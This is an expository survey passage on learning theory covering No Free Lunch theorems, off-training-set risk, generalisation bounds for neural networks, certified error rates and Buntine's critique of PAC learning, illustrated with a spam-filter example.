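If a training sample leaves some inputs unseen, the off-training-set risk averaged uniformly over all target labellings is 1/2, whatever the input distribution and learning method.

For noisy labels, "uniformly" means that each email's probability of being spam is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each email. Whether or not the labels are noisy, an unseen email is as likely to be spam as not, and the sample contains no information about its label. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf explain the average error by pairing distributions. For each distribution on which a classifier does well on the unseen points, there is an inverse distribution on which it does equally badly.

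The theorem depends on how we score errors. Suppose the label is a whole number from 0 to 18 and the loss is the square of the difference between prediction and label. If all labels are equally likely, always predicting 9 gives a mean loss of 30, and always predicting 0 gives 111. If we only count errors, the two methods have the same mean loss.

It also depends on the uniform average, which gives nearly all its weight to targets without any pattern. Suppose there are a million unseen emails, all equally likely. A given filter errs on fewer than 49% of them for less than 1 in 10^86 of the possible labellings. The filter's error rate is almost exactly 50% for almost every target, so the 50% average does not come from great successes offsetting great failures. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) objects that someone who started from this uniform weighting would,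 after 1,000 years of blue skies, think a green sky tomorrow just as likely as a blue one.

This also explains why the theorem is compatible with the test-set bound, which holds for every target and gave 2.25% for a filter with 200 errors in 10,000. If coin tosses had decided the labels, the filter's true risk would be 50%, and the bound would fail on any sample where the filter made only 200 errors. But for a filter fixed in advance, the probability of such a sample is below 1 in 10^2,500, a tiny fraction of the 5% failure probability that δ allows.

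Wolpert did not claim that all methods do equally well in practice. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) restates the result as a formula in which a method's expected error depends on how well its guesses from the data align with the targets that are actually likely given those data. A method can be well aligned, but the mathematics alone can't establish that it is. Sutherland has heard of a well-known theorist who took the theorem more literally and, when scientists asked for help with an applied problem, replied that it was impossible to help without knowing their field. Sutherland answers that the world is not uniformly random and that experience shows some classes work better than others. A later section considers whether experience can justify such a preference.

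### Unseen emails and all emails

Since ordinary generalisation bounds limit L_D(h), which counts seen and unseen emails alike, it may look as if they have no bearing on off-training-set risk. Whether they do depends on the *sample coverage* c, the probability that a new email is one that already occurred in the sample. The true risk is a weighted average:

L_D(h) = c · (error rate on seen emails) + (1 − c) · (error rate on unseen emails).

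The off-training-set risk therefore differs from L_D(h) by at most c, and is never more than L_D(h)/(1 − c).

A sample often covers a negligible share of the probability. If each email has b yes-or-no features and all 2^b combinations are equally likely, m emails cover at most m·2^(−b) of the probability. Sterkenburg and Grünwald calculate that this is about one in a million for 40 features and a million emails.

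Real inputs are not equally likely, so Roos, Grünwald and colleagues (2005), in *Generalization to Unseen Cases*, found a way to estimate the coverage from the sample. If a small number of emails made up much of D, some of them would turn up more than once. A sample with few repeats is therefore evidence of low coverage. With r repeats, the coverage is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

3·√( (ln(4/δ) + 2r·ln m) / 2m ).

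This holds for every D and for all hypotheses at once, however rich H is, because the coverage has nothing to do with the hypotheses. If the makers' 10,000 test emails contain no repeats, the formula gives a coverage of at most 4.4%. The filter's limit of 2.25% then becomes 2.25/0.956, or 2.35%, on emails that do not occur in the test sample. (Each of the two limits may fail with probability 5%, so the combined confidence is 90%.)

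Roos and colleagues computed a sharper version for 17 data sets from the UCI repository. For 11 of them, the two risks could differ by at most 17 points, and for the best of these by at most 3.5. For four, the limit was above 50 points and therefore useless. One of the four was a set of 20,000 images of letters, of which 1,332 were repeats. These figures are upper limits, so the actual differences may be much smaller. Still, they show that repeats matter in practice, even for measurements on a continuous scale, because people round them.

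### Choosing the filter with the most errors

Consider a perverse method, *anti-ERM*, which picks the filter in H with the most errors on the sample. According to the Wolpert–Schaffer theorem, ERM and anti-ERM have the same average off-training-set risk, 1/2. Yet learning theory guarantees that ERM comes close to the best filter in H. Sterkenburg and Grünwald state the guarantee for averages over samples. For every D,

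mean true risk of ERM ≤ risk of the best filter in H + √( ln|H| / 2m ),

mean true risk of anti-ERM ≥ risk of the worst filter in H − √( ln|H| / 2m ).

With a million filters and 10,000 emails, the square-root term is 2.6 percentage points. If the best filter misclassifies 1% of mail and the worst misclassifies 99%, ERM's average error is at most 3.6% and anti-ERM's is at least 96.4%.

Wolpert explained the puzzle by arguing that the two results concern different kinds of risk. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this can't be the whole answer, because the two kinds are practically equal with 40 features. Their explanation is that the best and worst filters have almost the same risk under the uniform average. ERM has a mean risk of 50% and is within 2.6 points of the best filter, so the best filter must average at least 47.4%. By the same reasoning, the worst averages at most 52.6%.

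The true range is far narrower. With 2^40 equally likely emails, each filter's error rate is an average over about a trillion random numbers, so even the best of a million filters has an error rate only about a ten-thousandth of a percentage point below 50%. The ERM guarantee is still correct, but no filter in H is meaningfully better than guessing. The same would be true of any million filters the makers could have chosen in advance.

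Anti-ERM also beats ERM for some particular targets, but the two inequalities limit when this can happen. ERM's mean risk is within 2.6 points of the best filter's risk, and anti-ERM's is within 2.6 points of the worst filter's. If anti-ERM has the lower mean risk, the worst filter in H can therefore be at most 5.3 points worse than the best. If anti-ERM also does better than a coin toss and ERM does worse, every filter in H has a risk within a few points of 50%. So the makers can prefer ERM without knowing anything about D, because either it does better than anti-ERM or the choice between the two hardly matters. This argument needs a class that is small relative to the sample. For a class rich enough to fit any labels, the square root exceeds 1/2 and the inequalities no longer separate the methods.

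### Size is not suitability

The guarantee for ERM is relative to the lowest error in H, so the makers need a class that contains a good filter. The complexity measures in the added term do not help them find such a class.

Suppose we toss a coin once for every possible email to mark it "keep" or "flip". We then change every filter in H so that it gives its usual answer on "keep" emails and the opposite answer on "flip" emails. On any set of emails, this reverses the same positions in every pattern of labels, so patterns that differed before still differ. The new class therefore produces exactly as many patterns on each set as the old one, shatters the same sets and has the same VC dimension.

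Scrambling the capital-letter filters in this way leaves the VC dimension at 1, so Vapnik's bound still limits the gap to 3.8 points at 10,000 emails. If the correct rule is to block everything with more than 30% capitals, the original class contains a perfect filter, while every scrambled filter errs on about half of a varied stream of mail. If the correct rule is the scrambled version of that one, the scrambled class contains the perfect filter and every original filter errs on about half.

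The other measures have the same property. Rademacher complexity uses fair coin flips, which remain fair if we reverse them according to a fixed table. In a PAC-Bayes bound, scrambling the prior and the posterior in the same way does not change the divergence between them. Ebtekar and colleagues add that bounds based on stability do not favour any particular form of hypothesis either.

For predictors that add up weighted features, the Rademacher complexity of all weight settings within a given distance of a point depends on that distance, not on the point. For example, the class of all settings within distance 1 of zero has the same complexity as the class of all settings within distance 1 of any other point. The usual upper limit on the complexity grows with the largest weights allowed only because people write the proof for classes centred at zero, so it does not show that predictors with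 small weights are inherently easier to learn.

In the 19-input example, the straight lines and the cubics that begin x³ − 4x² form classes of equal size, so both get the same bound. Yet each class does badly on most samples when the target comes from the other. Preferring low-degree polynomials does not solve this in general. Ebtekar and colleagues mention a function that is easy to describe: it is 0 for inputs up to 9 and 10 for larger inputs. A non-constant cubic can match it at no more than six of the 19 inputs. The best match in the class of cubics is the constant 0, which is wrong at nine inputs.

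The data can help to choose between a few classes. If the makers write down both the capital-letter class and one scrambled version of it in advance, they can search both, and the number of patterns in the union bound only doubles. But they can't do this for every possible table, because the scrambled classes together contain every possible filter, which makes the bound vacuous. Sutherland concludes that the theory provides no objective notion of a simple hypothesis, only ways to show that the members of a set are similar enough to one another.

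### Can the data show that a whole class is poor?

Suppose the makers have trained a filter that errs on 12% of new mail. They should improve the training if H contains a better filter, or change the class if 12% is about as good as H gets. To find out which, they need a lower bound on the risk of the best filter in H.

An upper limit on the best filter's true risk is easy to get, since the best filter in H is at least as good as the one already tested. A lower limit is also possible when H is small relative to the sample, because uniform convergence also limits how far any filter's true risk can fall below its empirical risk. So if every filter in H makes many errors on the sample, every filter has a high true risk.

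For rich classes, *Are all models wrong?* (2025) proves that no useful lower limit exists without assumptions about D. Suppose a procedure takes m emails and returns a number that, for every D, is with probability at least 1 − δ no greater than the risk of the best filter in H. Suppose also that emails from D practically never repeat and that H can fit any labels on N different emails. Now draw a pool of N labelled emails from D, and let a second source pick emails from the pool at random, with replacement. Some filter in H is perfect on the pool, so the best risk for this second source is zero, and the procedure must return zero with probability at least 1 − δ.

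But as long as the second source does not pick the same email twice, its m emails look exactly like m fresh draws from D. The chance of a repeat is at most m²/2N. On mail from D itself, the procedure can therefore return a number above zero with probability at most

δ + m²/2N.

With 10,000 emails, δ = 0.05 and a class H that can fit ten billion emails, the procedure can rule out a perfect filter in H in at most 5.5% of samples. This holds even if the labels under D are coin tosses, so that every filter in H errs half the time.

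The threshold is the square of the sample size, here 100 million. A decision tree of unlimited size can separate any number of different emails, so the obstacle exists at every sample size. A filter that adds up word scores can fit about as many emails as it has words, so the theorem has little bearing on it until it scores far more than 100 million words. When the number of emails a class can fit is between m and m², a lower limit is sometimes possible. Suppose that all mail consists of a million equally common messages, that a coin toss decides the label each time one arrives, and that H contains every filter. Among 10,000 emails there will be about 50 pairs of identical messages. The two labels will differ in about 25 of those pairs, and even one such pair proves that no filter can be perfect on this mail.

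## How tight the bounds are for neural networks

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, and training adjusts the numbers, called *weights*, on the connections between them. Many modern networks have far more weights than training examples. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues tested whether such networks can fit random labels. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures that each show one of ten kinds of object, and gave every training picture a random label. A network with 1.65 million weights learned all 50,000 random labels, but it classified only about 10% of the test pictures correctly, no better than guessing. When the same network was trained in the same way on the real labels, it again made no errors on the training pictures, and it classified about 86% of the test pictures correctly.

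The generalisation gap was therefore 90 points in one run and 14 in the other, although the class H, the pictures, the sample size and the training method were the same. A distribution-free bound must hold for both runs. If its added term depends only on what the runs share, the term must be about 0.9 or more for the random labels, and so for the real ones too, which makes the bound vacuous. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity have this problem because neither depends on the labels. Even quite small networks can fit random labels. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2m + d weights can fit any labels on m different inputs of d numbers each. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so about 103,000 weights are enough for the whole training set.

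### Smaller classes that depend on the training

One response is to shrink H to the networks that training reaches on real data. Many bounds of this type replace the number of weights with a measure of their size, such as how far they move from their random starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked how these bounds change as the sample grows. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using stochastic gradient descent on one example at a time. They stopped training each network once it classified 99% of the training digits correctly by a fixed margin.

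The test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43), where m is the number of training examples, but the bounds grew roughly as m^0.68 because the weights moved further when there were more examples to fit. Doubling the sample cut the test error by about a quarter and raised the bounds by about 60%. The bounds scaled better with m when each training step used more examples. They are also enormous. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) computed one for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and got an upper limit of 3.8 × 10^21 per cent.

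Nagarajan and Kolter then gave uniform convergence the most favourable class possible, containing only the classifiers that the training method produces from typical samples, and built a case where it still fails. Each input has a short part and a long part. The short part is 2y·u, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed arrow of length 1/√m. The long part consists of D random numbers with variance 32/D that have nothing to do with the label. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the sign of the total. One step of gradient descent from zero gives these weights:

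- for the short part, 2m·u;
- for the long part, the sum over the training examples of y_i times the noise in example i.

On a new input, the short part contributes 2m·u · 2y·u = 4y to the total. The long part contributes a random number of typical size 32·√(m/D), which is 0.32 if D is 10,000 times m, so the classifier is almost always right.

If we reverse the sign of all the noise in the training sample, the classifier gets every example in the reversed sample wrong. The weights contain each training example's own noise, so the reversed noise contributes about −32y to the total, which outweighs the 4y from the short part. But the noise has a bell-curve distribution that is symmetric about zero, so the reversed sample was as likely to be drawn as the original.

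A uniform convergence bound may fail on a set of bad samples with total probability at most δ, but on every other sample it must hold for all classifiers at once. The samples that are bad, or whose reversal is bad, have a total probability of at most 2δ. If δ is at most 1/4, a sample and its reversal are therefore both good with probability at least 1/2. A classifier trained on such a sample has a true risk ε close to zero, but its empirical risk on the reversed sample is 1. Any two-sided bound on the gap between the two risks must therefore be at least 1 − ε.

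The same thing happened when Nagarajan and Kolter trained a neural network with 100,000 hidden units to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell as the sample grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified every point. They conjecture that gradient descent generally finds boundaries that are simple on a large scale, and so generalise well, but have tiny distortions around the training points.

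### A good classifier that looks bad

In these examples the reversed sample makes a good classifier look bad, but an upper limit on the true risk only has to guard against a bad classifier that looks good. Every classifier in Nagarajan and Kolter's restricted class has a true risk of at most ε, so its true risk can't exceed its empirical risk by more than ε on any sample. One-sided uniform convergence therefore holds trivially, and Ebtekar and colleagues point out that no theorem like theirs is possible in the one-sided case. Nagarajan and Kolter state that their theorem covers only two-sided bounds. They reply that existing techniques are two-sided, that even PAC-Bayes bounds are nearly vacuous in their examples, and that they know of no easy way to make these tools purely one-sided.

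One-sided uniform convergence can also fail where learning succeeds, and Ebtekar and colleagues list three cases. One is an exercise in the textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, in which a learner estimates many quantities from incomplete records and its loss is the sum of squared errors on the entries that are present. Suppose there are 10,000 quantities, all truly 0, and each record omits each quantity with probability one half. In a sample of ten records, about ten quantities will be missing from all ten. An estimate that is 1 for one of these and 0 for everything else fits the sample perfectly, but its average loss on a new record is one half. Yet a method that penalises large estimates can learn this problem from a number of records that doesn't depend on the number of quantities.

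Another case uses linear regression with a huge number of nearly irrelevant features. The method picks the smallest weights that fit the sample exactly, and its predictions become accurate as the sample grows. In 2020 Lijia Zhou and colleagues conjectured that one-sided uniform convergence fails for the class of all weights no larger than the chosen ones. Ebtekar and colleagues proved the conjecture, showing that the largest excess of true over empirical risk in that class grows, on average, without limit. This case is only indirect evidence about classifiers, because squared error is unbounded and the class includes predictors that the method never produces. Ebtekar and colleagues consider it still unclear whether uniform convergence can explain why practical networks don't overfit.

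The bounds that Leroux and colleagues survey avoid Nagarajan and Kolter's construction in another way. They limit only the one-sided gap, and only for the weights that training passed through on the given sample, so they don't require a network trained on one sample to do well on its reversal. But the added term includes a measure of how strongly that path depends on the data, which is intractable for the usual training methods (see the section on computable terms).

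### Why no formula is tight everywhere

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, proved a limit on every bound that depends only on the sample, the learned hypothesis and the class. Their setting is that of the coin-tossing opponent in the previous section, here with d emails, of which the makers see at most d/2. Consider two ways in which the makers might end up with a filter that makes no errors on the sample:

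- Their method happens to favour the correct filter and returns it. The true risk is zero.
- Their method picks at random among the filters in H that fit the sample. As in the opponent's proof, the true risk is then about 1/4 or more.

The same filter and sample can arise in either way, so the formula must return the same number for both. Every number is at least 1/8 away from 0 or from 1/4. Gastpar and colleagues conclude that, for any formula, at least one of the two situations produces errors of about 1/8 or more in at least roughly half of all cases.

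Such a formula can still be a valid bound, since a bound may be too high but not too low. A formula that returned 40% for every filter would be correct in both situations, but 40 points too high whenever the makers had found the correct filter. A formula can also give low limits to a few filters, such as those with short descriptions, and be tight whenever the correct filter is one of them and the method finds it. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out tight bounds for particular networks on particular data, but it implies that such a bound is loose for many other methods and distributions. This fits an earlier study by Yiding Jiang and colleagues, who tested more than a dozen published bounds and found none that was tight in all their experiments.

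Allowing the formula to depend on the training method helps only partly. It helps when a method ignores its data and always returns the same filter, because the empirical risk is then an excellent estimate of the true risk. But Gastpar and colleagues prove that a method cannot both learn certain rich sets of targets and have a bound that is tight for every distribution. One such set is the *parity functions*, which depend on whether the number of ones in certain positions of the input is odd or even. For a method that learns a suitable subset of them, every formula is sometimes off by at least 25 percentage points.

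### Certified error rates

The Occam and PAC-Bayes bounds of the earlier section are not automatically vacuous for networks that can fit random labels, because their added term depends on the network that training produced. The difficulty is describing that network briefly. With 50,000 examples, the description can be at most about 1,400 bits (180 bytes) long if the Occam term is to stay within ten percentage points. Writing out every weight of a network with ten million 32-bit weights takes 320 million bits.

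In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound for networks with many more weights than examples. They placed bell curves around the trained weights and adjusted the curves to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound, so the result applies to a network that draws its weights at random from them. María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2021) obtained bounds close to the measured error for randomised networks by fitting the prior to part of the training data. In 2019 Wenda Zhou and colleagues instead compressed the trained network and applied an Occam-type bound to the compressed version. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues (2022) found much shorter descriptions of trained networks by letting training move the weights in only a few directions and then rounding the result.

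*Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists these results next to its own. The table combines its figures with those of Bazinet and colleagues. Each data set has 10,000 test pictures, so we can also calculate the plain test-set bound for the same measured error at δ = 0.05.

| Source | Data and network | Measured error | Certified limit | Test-set bound | Certified predictor |
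|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | MNIST, 600 hidden units | about 2.5% | about 17% | 2.8% | Randomised network |
| Zhou and colleagues (2019) | MNIST, LeNet-5 | about 1% | about 46% | 1.2% | Compressed network |
| Lotfi and colleagues | MNIST, LeNet-5 | about 1% | 11.6% | 1.2% | Compressed network |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | MNIST, fully connected | about 1.4% | about 2.3% | 1.6% | Randomised network |
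| Bazinet and colleagues | MNIST, small convolutional network | 0.50% | 1.8% | 0.63% | Trained network |
| Göring and colleagues | MNIST, ResNet-18 | 0.6% | 2.6% | 0.74% | Trained network |
| Bazinet and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5.8% | 17.4% | 6.2% | Trained network |
| Göring and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.3% | 12.4% | 4.6% | Trained network |
| Göring and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 19.4% | 44.6% | 20.1% | Trained network |

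Dziugaite and Roy's task was easier than the other MNIST tasks because they only separated the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Bazinet and colleagues used 99% confidence, which raises their limits slightly. On harder data, compression alone gives weak results. Lotfi and colleagues certified error rates of at most 58.2% on CIFAR-10 and 94.6% on CIFAR-100, where guessing has error rates of 90% and 99%. In every row the test-set bound is lower than the certified limit, but it is valid only if the test images played no part in choosing the network. That is less certain for these data sets after years of shared use.

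Language models, which predict the next word or piece of a word in a text, pose two further problems. Their loss has no upper limit, and neighbouring words depend on each other, so they are not i.i.d. examples. Researchers usually limit the loss by mixing a little of the uniform distribution into the model's probabilities. If the uniform distribution's share is one in a thousand and there are C possible answers, the loss cannot exceed ln(1,000·C), and the bound's added term is multiplied by that limit. Wilson (2025) reports in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that researchers have also adapted the bounds to dependent words and obtained non-vacuous results for models with billions of weights.

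Bazinet and colleagues trained two language models, DistilBERT and GPT2, to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, and computed bounds on their loss. On a scale from 0 to 0.18, DistilBERT had a test loss of 0.012 and a bound of 0.059, and GPT2 had a test loss of 0.010 and a bound of 0.152. The bound for GPT2 is weak. If the loss depends on the probability the model gives the correct label, as its maximum suggests, a model that always gave both labels 50% would have a loss of only 0.08. Bazinet and colleagues also report bounds below 50% on the error rates of both models.

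### Certifying the trained network itself

A bound for a compressed or randomised network doesn't cover the network that people actually use. Bazinet and colleagues close the gap with a *surrogate*, a second predictor h that has a good bound of its own. If the trained network f errs on an input, either h errs too or the two disagree. So

L_D(f) ≤ L_D(h) + P[f(x) ≠ h(x)].

Measuring disagreement takes no labels, so the makers can run both predictors on fresh unlabelled inputs and apply the binomial tail inversion to the number of disagreements.

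The limit depends heavily on the surrogate. For the same CIFAR-10 network with a test error of 5.8%, a randomised surrogate gave a limit of 28.1% and a compressed one gave 35.1%. The compressed surrogate had a test error of 15.0% and a certified limit of 20.2%, and the disagreement term added the other 15 points of the 35.1%. When the network f is much better than the surrogate h, they disagree on most of the inputs h gets wrong, so the bound counts most of h's errors twice.

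Göring and colleagues use the *features* that the network computes in its last hidden layer, a list of numbers for each picture. They divide the training pictures into five parts and train five extra networks, each without one of the parts. For each extra network they measure three rates:

- how often the nearest-neighbour rule, applied to the network's features, errs on the omitted pictures;
- how often that rule and the extra network disagree on those pictures;
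- how often the extra network and the full network disagree on fresh unlabelled pictures.

The full network can err only on an input where at least one of the three events happens, so its true risk is at most the sum of their true rates. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the measured rates were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%, which add up to 8.7%. Allowances for sampling error raise the bound to 12.4%. The method gives loose bounds when the features are poor. A small vision transformer, a type of network that usually needs more data, had a test error of 37.1% on CIFAR-100 and a vacuous bound of 99.3%.

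Göring and colleagues also report much smaller error bounds using DINOv2, a network that other researchers had already trained on a large collection of images. For a nearest-neighbour classifier built on DINOv2's features, the bound was 1.4% on CIFAR-10, against a measured error of 0.9%, and 23.1% on ImageNet's thousand labels, against 20.9%. These are test-set bounds with a small allowance for choosing the number of neighbours, and they give no information about how DINOv2 learned its features.

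### How much of this is held-out testing

The tightest of these certificates are tight mostly because some examples were kept out of training. The 17.4% certificate from Bazinet and colleagues comes from a surrogate trained on a random subset of the training pictures and tested on the rest, so it is a test-set bound plus a disagreement term. For their compressed and randomised surrogates, the second stage of the procedure did little more than test the result of the first. The compressed surrogate started from a network already trained on half of the pictures, and the part that counted towards the bound took up about 30 bytes and improved the network only marginally, if at all. The randomised surrogate had already trained on 60–70% of the pictures, and its posterior ended up at a divergence of only 1.6 from its prior.

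Göring and colleagues could get a tighter upper bound on error more directly. Their method fixes each extra network without using the omitted pictures, so the network's error count on those pictures already gives a test-set bound. Whenever the extra network errs on an omitted picture, the nearest-neighbour rule either errs there or disagrees with the network, so using that rule can only loosen the bound.

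A user with 50,000 labelled pictures and no test set would also get a lower limit on the error rate by training on 40,000 and holding out 10,000. Göring and colleagues' figures allow an estimate for ResNet-50. A version trained on 40,000 pictures disagreed with the full one on 1.2% of fresh pictures, so its error rate on them was at most about 5.5%. A test-set bound from the 10,000 held-out pictures would then give a limit of about 5.9%, less than half of 12.4%. But that limit would cover only the network trained on 40,000 pictures, and extending it to the full network would add the disagreement term again.

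Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia (2026), in *From Privacy to Generalization*, object that a bound with a prior fitted to separate data doesn't explain why the prior avoids overfitting. They train the prior on the same examples that enter the bound, using a private form of stochastic gradient descent that limits each example's influence and adds noise at every step. The definition of differential privacy described earlier is too strict for this method, so they prove a result for a relaxed version, which limits how much the trained prior can reveal about the sample. The bound includes that amount alongside the divergence.

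On MNIST, a randomised network with 1.2 million weights misclassified 14.4% of the training digits and had an error bound of 23.3%, compared with 32.5% when the prior used no data. On CIFAR-10, a network with 13.2 million weights misclassified 64.8% of the training images and had a bound of 75.7%, while the data-free prior gave a vacuous bound. In both cases, most of the bound is the network's training error, which is far above that of ordinary networks. Noise in the weights generally reduces accuracy. When Göring and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the weights of a ResNet-18, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to 67%. A nearest-neighbour rule on the same noisy network's features was still 84% accurate, so the noise did most of its damage in the last step, from features to label.

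### Do the bounds explain deep learning?

Gastpar and colleagues distinguish between measuring a network's error and explaining it. A held-out set measures the error after training but gives little insight into why the method worked. A good generalisation bound would predict how learning methods behave under many conditions and could guide the design of new ones. Most bounds are no tighter than one computed from a test set, but on this view that matters less than whether they explain how networks behave.

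Wilson argues that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did", because learning needs no restriction on the hypothesis class H, only a *soft* preference for some hypotheses over others that fit equally well. Wilson's example is a polynomial of degree 15 with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term. It fits a straight line to points that lie along one, and uses the higher-degree terms on complicated data. Across several kinds of data and sample sizes, it did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15. A similar polynomial of degree 150 fitted structured data sensibly and could also fit pure noise exactly, so the behaviour that Zhang and colleagues found is not peculiar to neural networks.

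The Occam bound handles the random-label experiment as Wilson claims. Specifying 50,000 random labels, each drawn from ten classes, takes about 166,000 bits. This makes the added term larger than 1, so the bound is vacuous for the network that memorised the labels, as it should be. A network that has found regularities in real pictures may have a far shorter description and therefore a smaller bound. The bound thus explains why the same architecture can generalise when trained on real labels but not when trained on random ones.

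These bounds do not explain how well the networks perform. When the prior is chosen without using any of the data, the error bounds in Göring and colleagues' collection are 11.6% on MNIST, where networks make about 1% errors, and 58.2% on CIFAR-10, where good ones make about 5%. The bounds also apply to the network given by whatever short description researchers manage to find, and that network is usually worse than the one they trained. They also assume that training on real data leads to networks with short descriptions.

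In a 2025 position paper, Shuofeng Zhang and Ard Louis argue that many generalisation measures for deep learning are fragile. A small change to training, such as a different learning rate, can barely affect the network yet change a measure's value, or even reverse its trend as the sample grows. In Nagarajan and Kolter's MNIST results, for example, whether the bounds rose steeply with the sample size depended on how many examples each training step used. A bound can also stay almost the same when the test error changes greatly. Bazinet and colleagues computed a bound based on dividing the inputs into regions, and it gave 87% for MNIST and 91% for CIFAR-10, although the networks' test errors differed by a factor of more than ten.

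This criticism mainly applies to measures calculated from the trained weights, such as the size of the weights. Wilson's case rests on the length of a network's description, which is less affected by rescaling the weights. Zhang and Louis also view a PAC-Bayes bound on the *functions* that a network can express more favourably. The two positions are therefore largely compatible. Wilson is right that the old theory allows for networks that fit noise and still generalise, but most of the quantities that people have put into the theory don't reliably predict which network will generalise better.

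Göring and colleagues looked for the cause of good generalisation in the networks' features. They trained six-layer networks on pictures of house numbers, with a penalty that pushed apart the features of pictures with the same label. The networks still fitted nearly all of the training labels, but their test accuracy fell towards 10%, the level of guessing, and the nearest-neighbour rule also got worse. The researchers take this as evidence that well-separated groups of features cause good generalisation. The experiment does show that a network can lose its ability to generalise while still fitting its sample. But the nearest-neighbour rule's error on omitted pictures is itself a measure of generalisation, so its rise as the network's accuracy fell is only weak evidence about causes. Göring and colleagues leave open how stochastic gradient descent builds well-separated features from real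 data.

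## What the confidence level refers to

The certified limits for neural networks hold with 95% or 99% confidence. In the template, δ limits the chance of drawing a misleading sample, so the confidence level is not the probability that a given network's true risk lies below its limit. The makers of the spam filter choose δ = 0.05 before the first test email arrives, and the emails don't change it. Langford therefore places these bounds in classical statistics, where all the randomness lies in the draw of the data.

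Once the makers have seen 200 errors in 10,000 emails, the sample has been drawn and nothing random remains. The filter's true risk is a fixed, unknown number that either lies below the limit of 2.25% or doesn't. The 95% describes the procedure that produced the limit, which gives a limit above the true risk for at least 95% of random samples.

The confidence level is the probability that a procedure will give a correct limit, which can differ greatly from how confident we should be in a particular limit once we have seen it. Suppose the makers of a filter don't test it, but roll a twenty-sided die. If they roll a 20, they report that the true risk is at most 0%, and otherwise that it is at most 100%. For every filter and every data distribution D, the report is correct with probability at least 95%, so it is a valid 95% upper limit. But if they roll a 20, the limit is certainly false unless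 the filter is perfect, and if they roll any other number, it is certainly true.

### A good score that is usually luck

The test-set bound uses the data much better than the die does, but something similar can happen to it. Suppose a testing firm receives a million spam filters, of which 999,000 guess at random and have a true risk of 50%, and 1,000 have a true risk of 10%. The firm tests each filter on ten fresh emails and computes the binomial upper limit on its risk at δ = 0.05.

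| Errors in ten emails | Upper limit | Guessers with this score | Good filters with this score | Share who are guessers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 976 | 349 | 74% |
| 1 | 39% | 9,756 | 387 | 96% |
| 2 or more | 51% or more | 988,268 | 264 | over 99.9% |

A filter with one error gets an upper limit of 39% on its true risk, but 96% of the filters with that score have a true risk of 50%. A customer who buys one of them would be wrong to think there is a 95% chance that its true risk is below 39%, because the chance is under 4%.

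The firm has nevertheless kept its guarantee. A guesser's limit is false only if the guesser makes at most one error, which happens in 11 tests out of 1,024, or about 1%. A good filter's limit is never false, since even a perfect score gives a limit of 26%. About 10,700 of the million limits are false, fewer than the 50,000 that δ allows. False limits are rare among all tests, but almost every test with one error gives a false limit.

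Testing each filter on more emails makes a very good score harder to get by luck. With 100 emails per filter, nearly all the good filters make 20 errors or fewer, but a guesser does so less than once in a billion tests. About 4.4% of the guessers still make 41 errors or fewer and so get a false limit, but most of these limits are only a few percentage points below 50%.

### Buntine's criticism

To *condition* on something is to treat it as given when calculating a probability. The probability that the limit is false is 96% conditioned on a score of one error, but 1% conditioned only on the filter being a guesser. Bayesian statistics aims to calculate the first kind of probability, conditioned on the data. It starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to each target or error rate, and updates it with the data. A Bayesian conclusion is reliable only if its prior is accurate, whereas a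 PAC-Bayes bound remains valid even with a poor prior.

Buntine argued in *A Critique of the Valiant Model* (1989) that PAC learning ignores the most important information available, which is the particular examples the learner received. His example is a steel plant that must decide which products to anneal. Six yes-or-no attributes distinguish 64 kinds of product and fully determine the right decision. If H contains every possible rule, it has 2^64 members. With m = 200 examples and 90% confidence (δ = 0.1), the realisable bound ln(|H|/δ)/m limits the error of any rule that fits the examples to 23%.

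The limit is 23% whichever 200 examples are drawn. If they include all 64 kinds of product, a rule that fits them can't be wrong about any product. If four kinds are missing, the rule can err only on those four, which are probably rare. Buntine accepts that a figure based on sample size alone makes sense for deciding how much data to collect, but objects to using it after the data have been collected.

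Buntine's own estimate puts a prior on how often each kind of product occurs, which has the same effect as adding half an example of each kind to the data. After 200 examples with four kinds missing, the mean estimate of the probability that the next product is of a missing kind is 4/464, or 0.9%. When Buntine tried the method on 24 simulated samples, its upper limit was usually just above the largest error that any fitting rule could make, but sometimes fell below it. The test favoured the method because Buntine had drawn the product frequencies from the same prior that the method assumed.

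The prior matters a good deal when the data are unusual. Buntine says that 200 repetitions of a single product should raise the estimated error, and with a prior of half an imaginary sighting per kind, the estimate is indeed 13.6%. With a full sighting per kind it is 24%. But with a hundredth of a sighting it is 0.3%, because 200 identical products then suggest that the plant makes hardly anything else. Buntine notes that the right choice of prior depends on the application, and we can't determine it from the 200 products.

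Another complaint is that a bound that holds for every rule that fits the data has to cover the worst of them. Buntine compares this to refusing an apple from a carton of 200 because up to three may be bad, even though a randomly picked apple is good with a probability of at least 98.5%. Buntine also objects that the model does not allow for a preference between rules that fit equally well, such as a preference for shorter ones.

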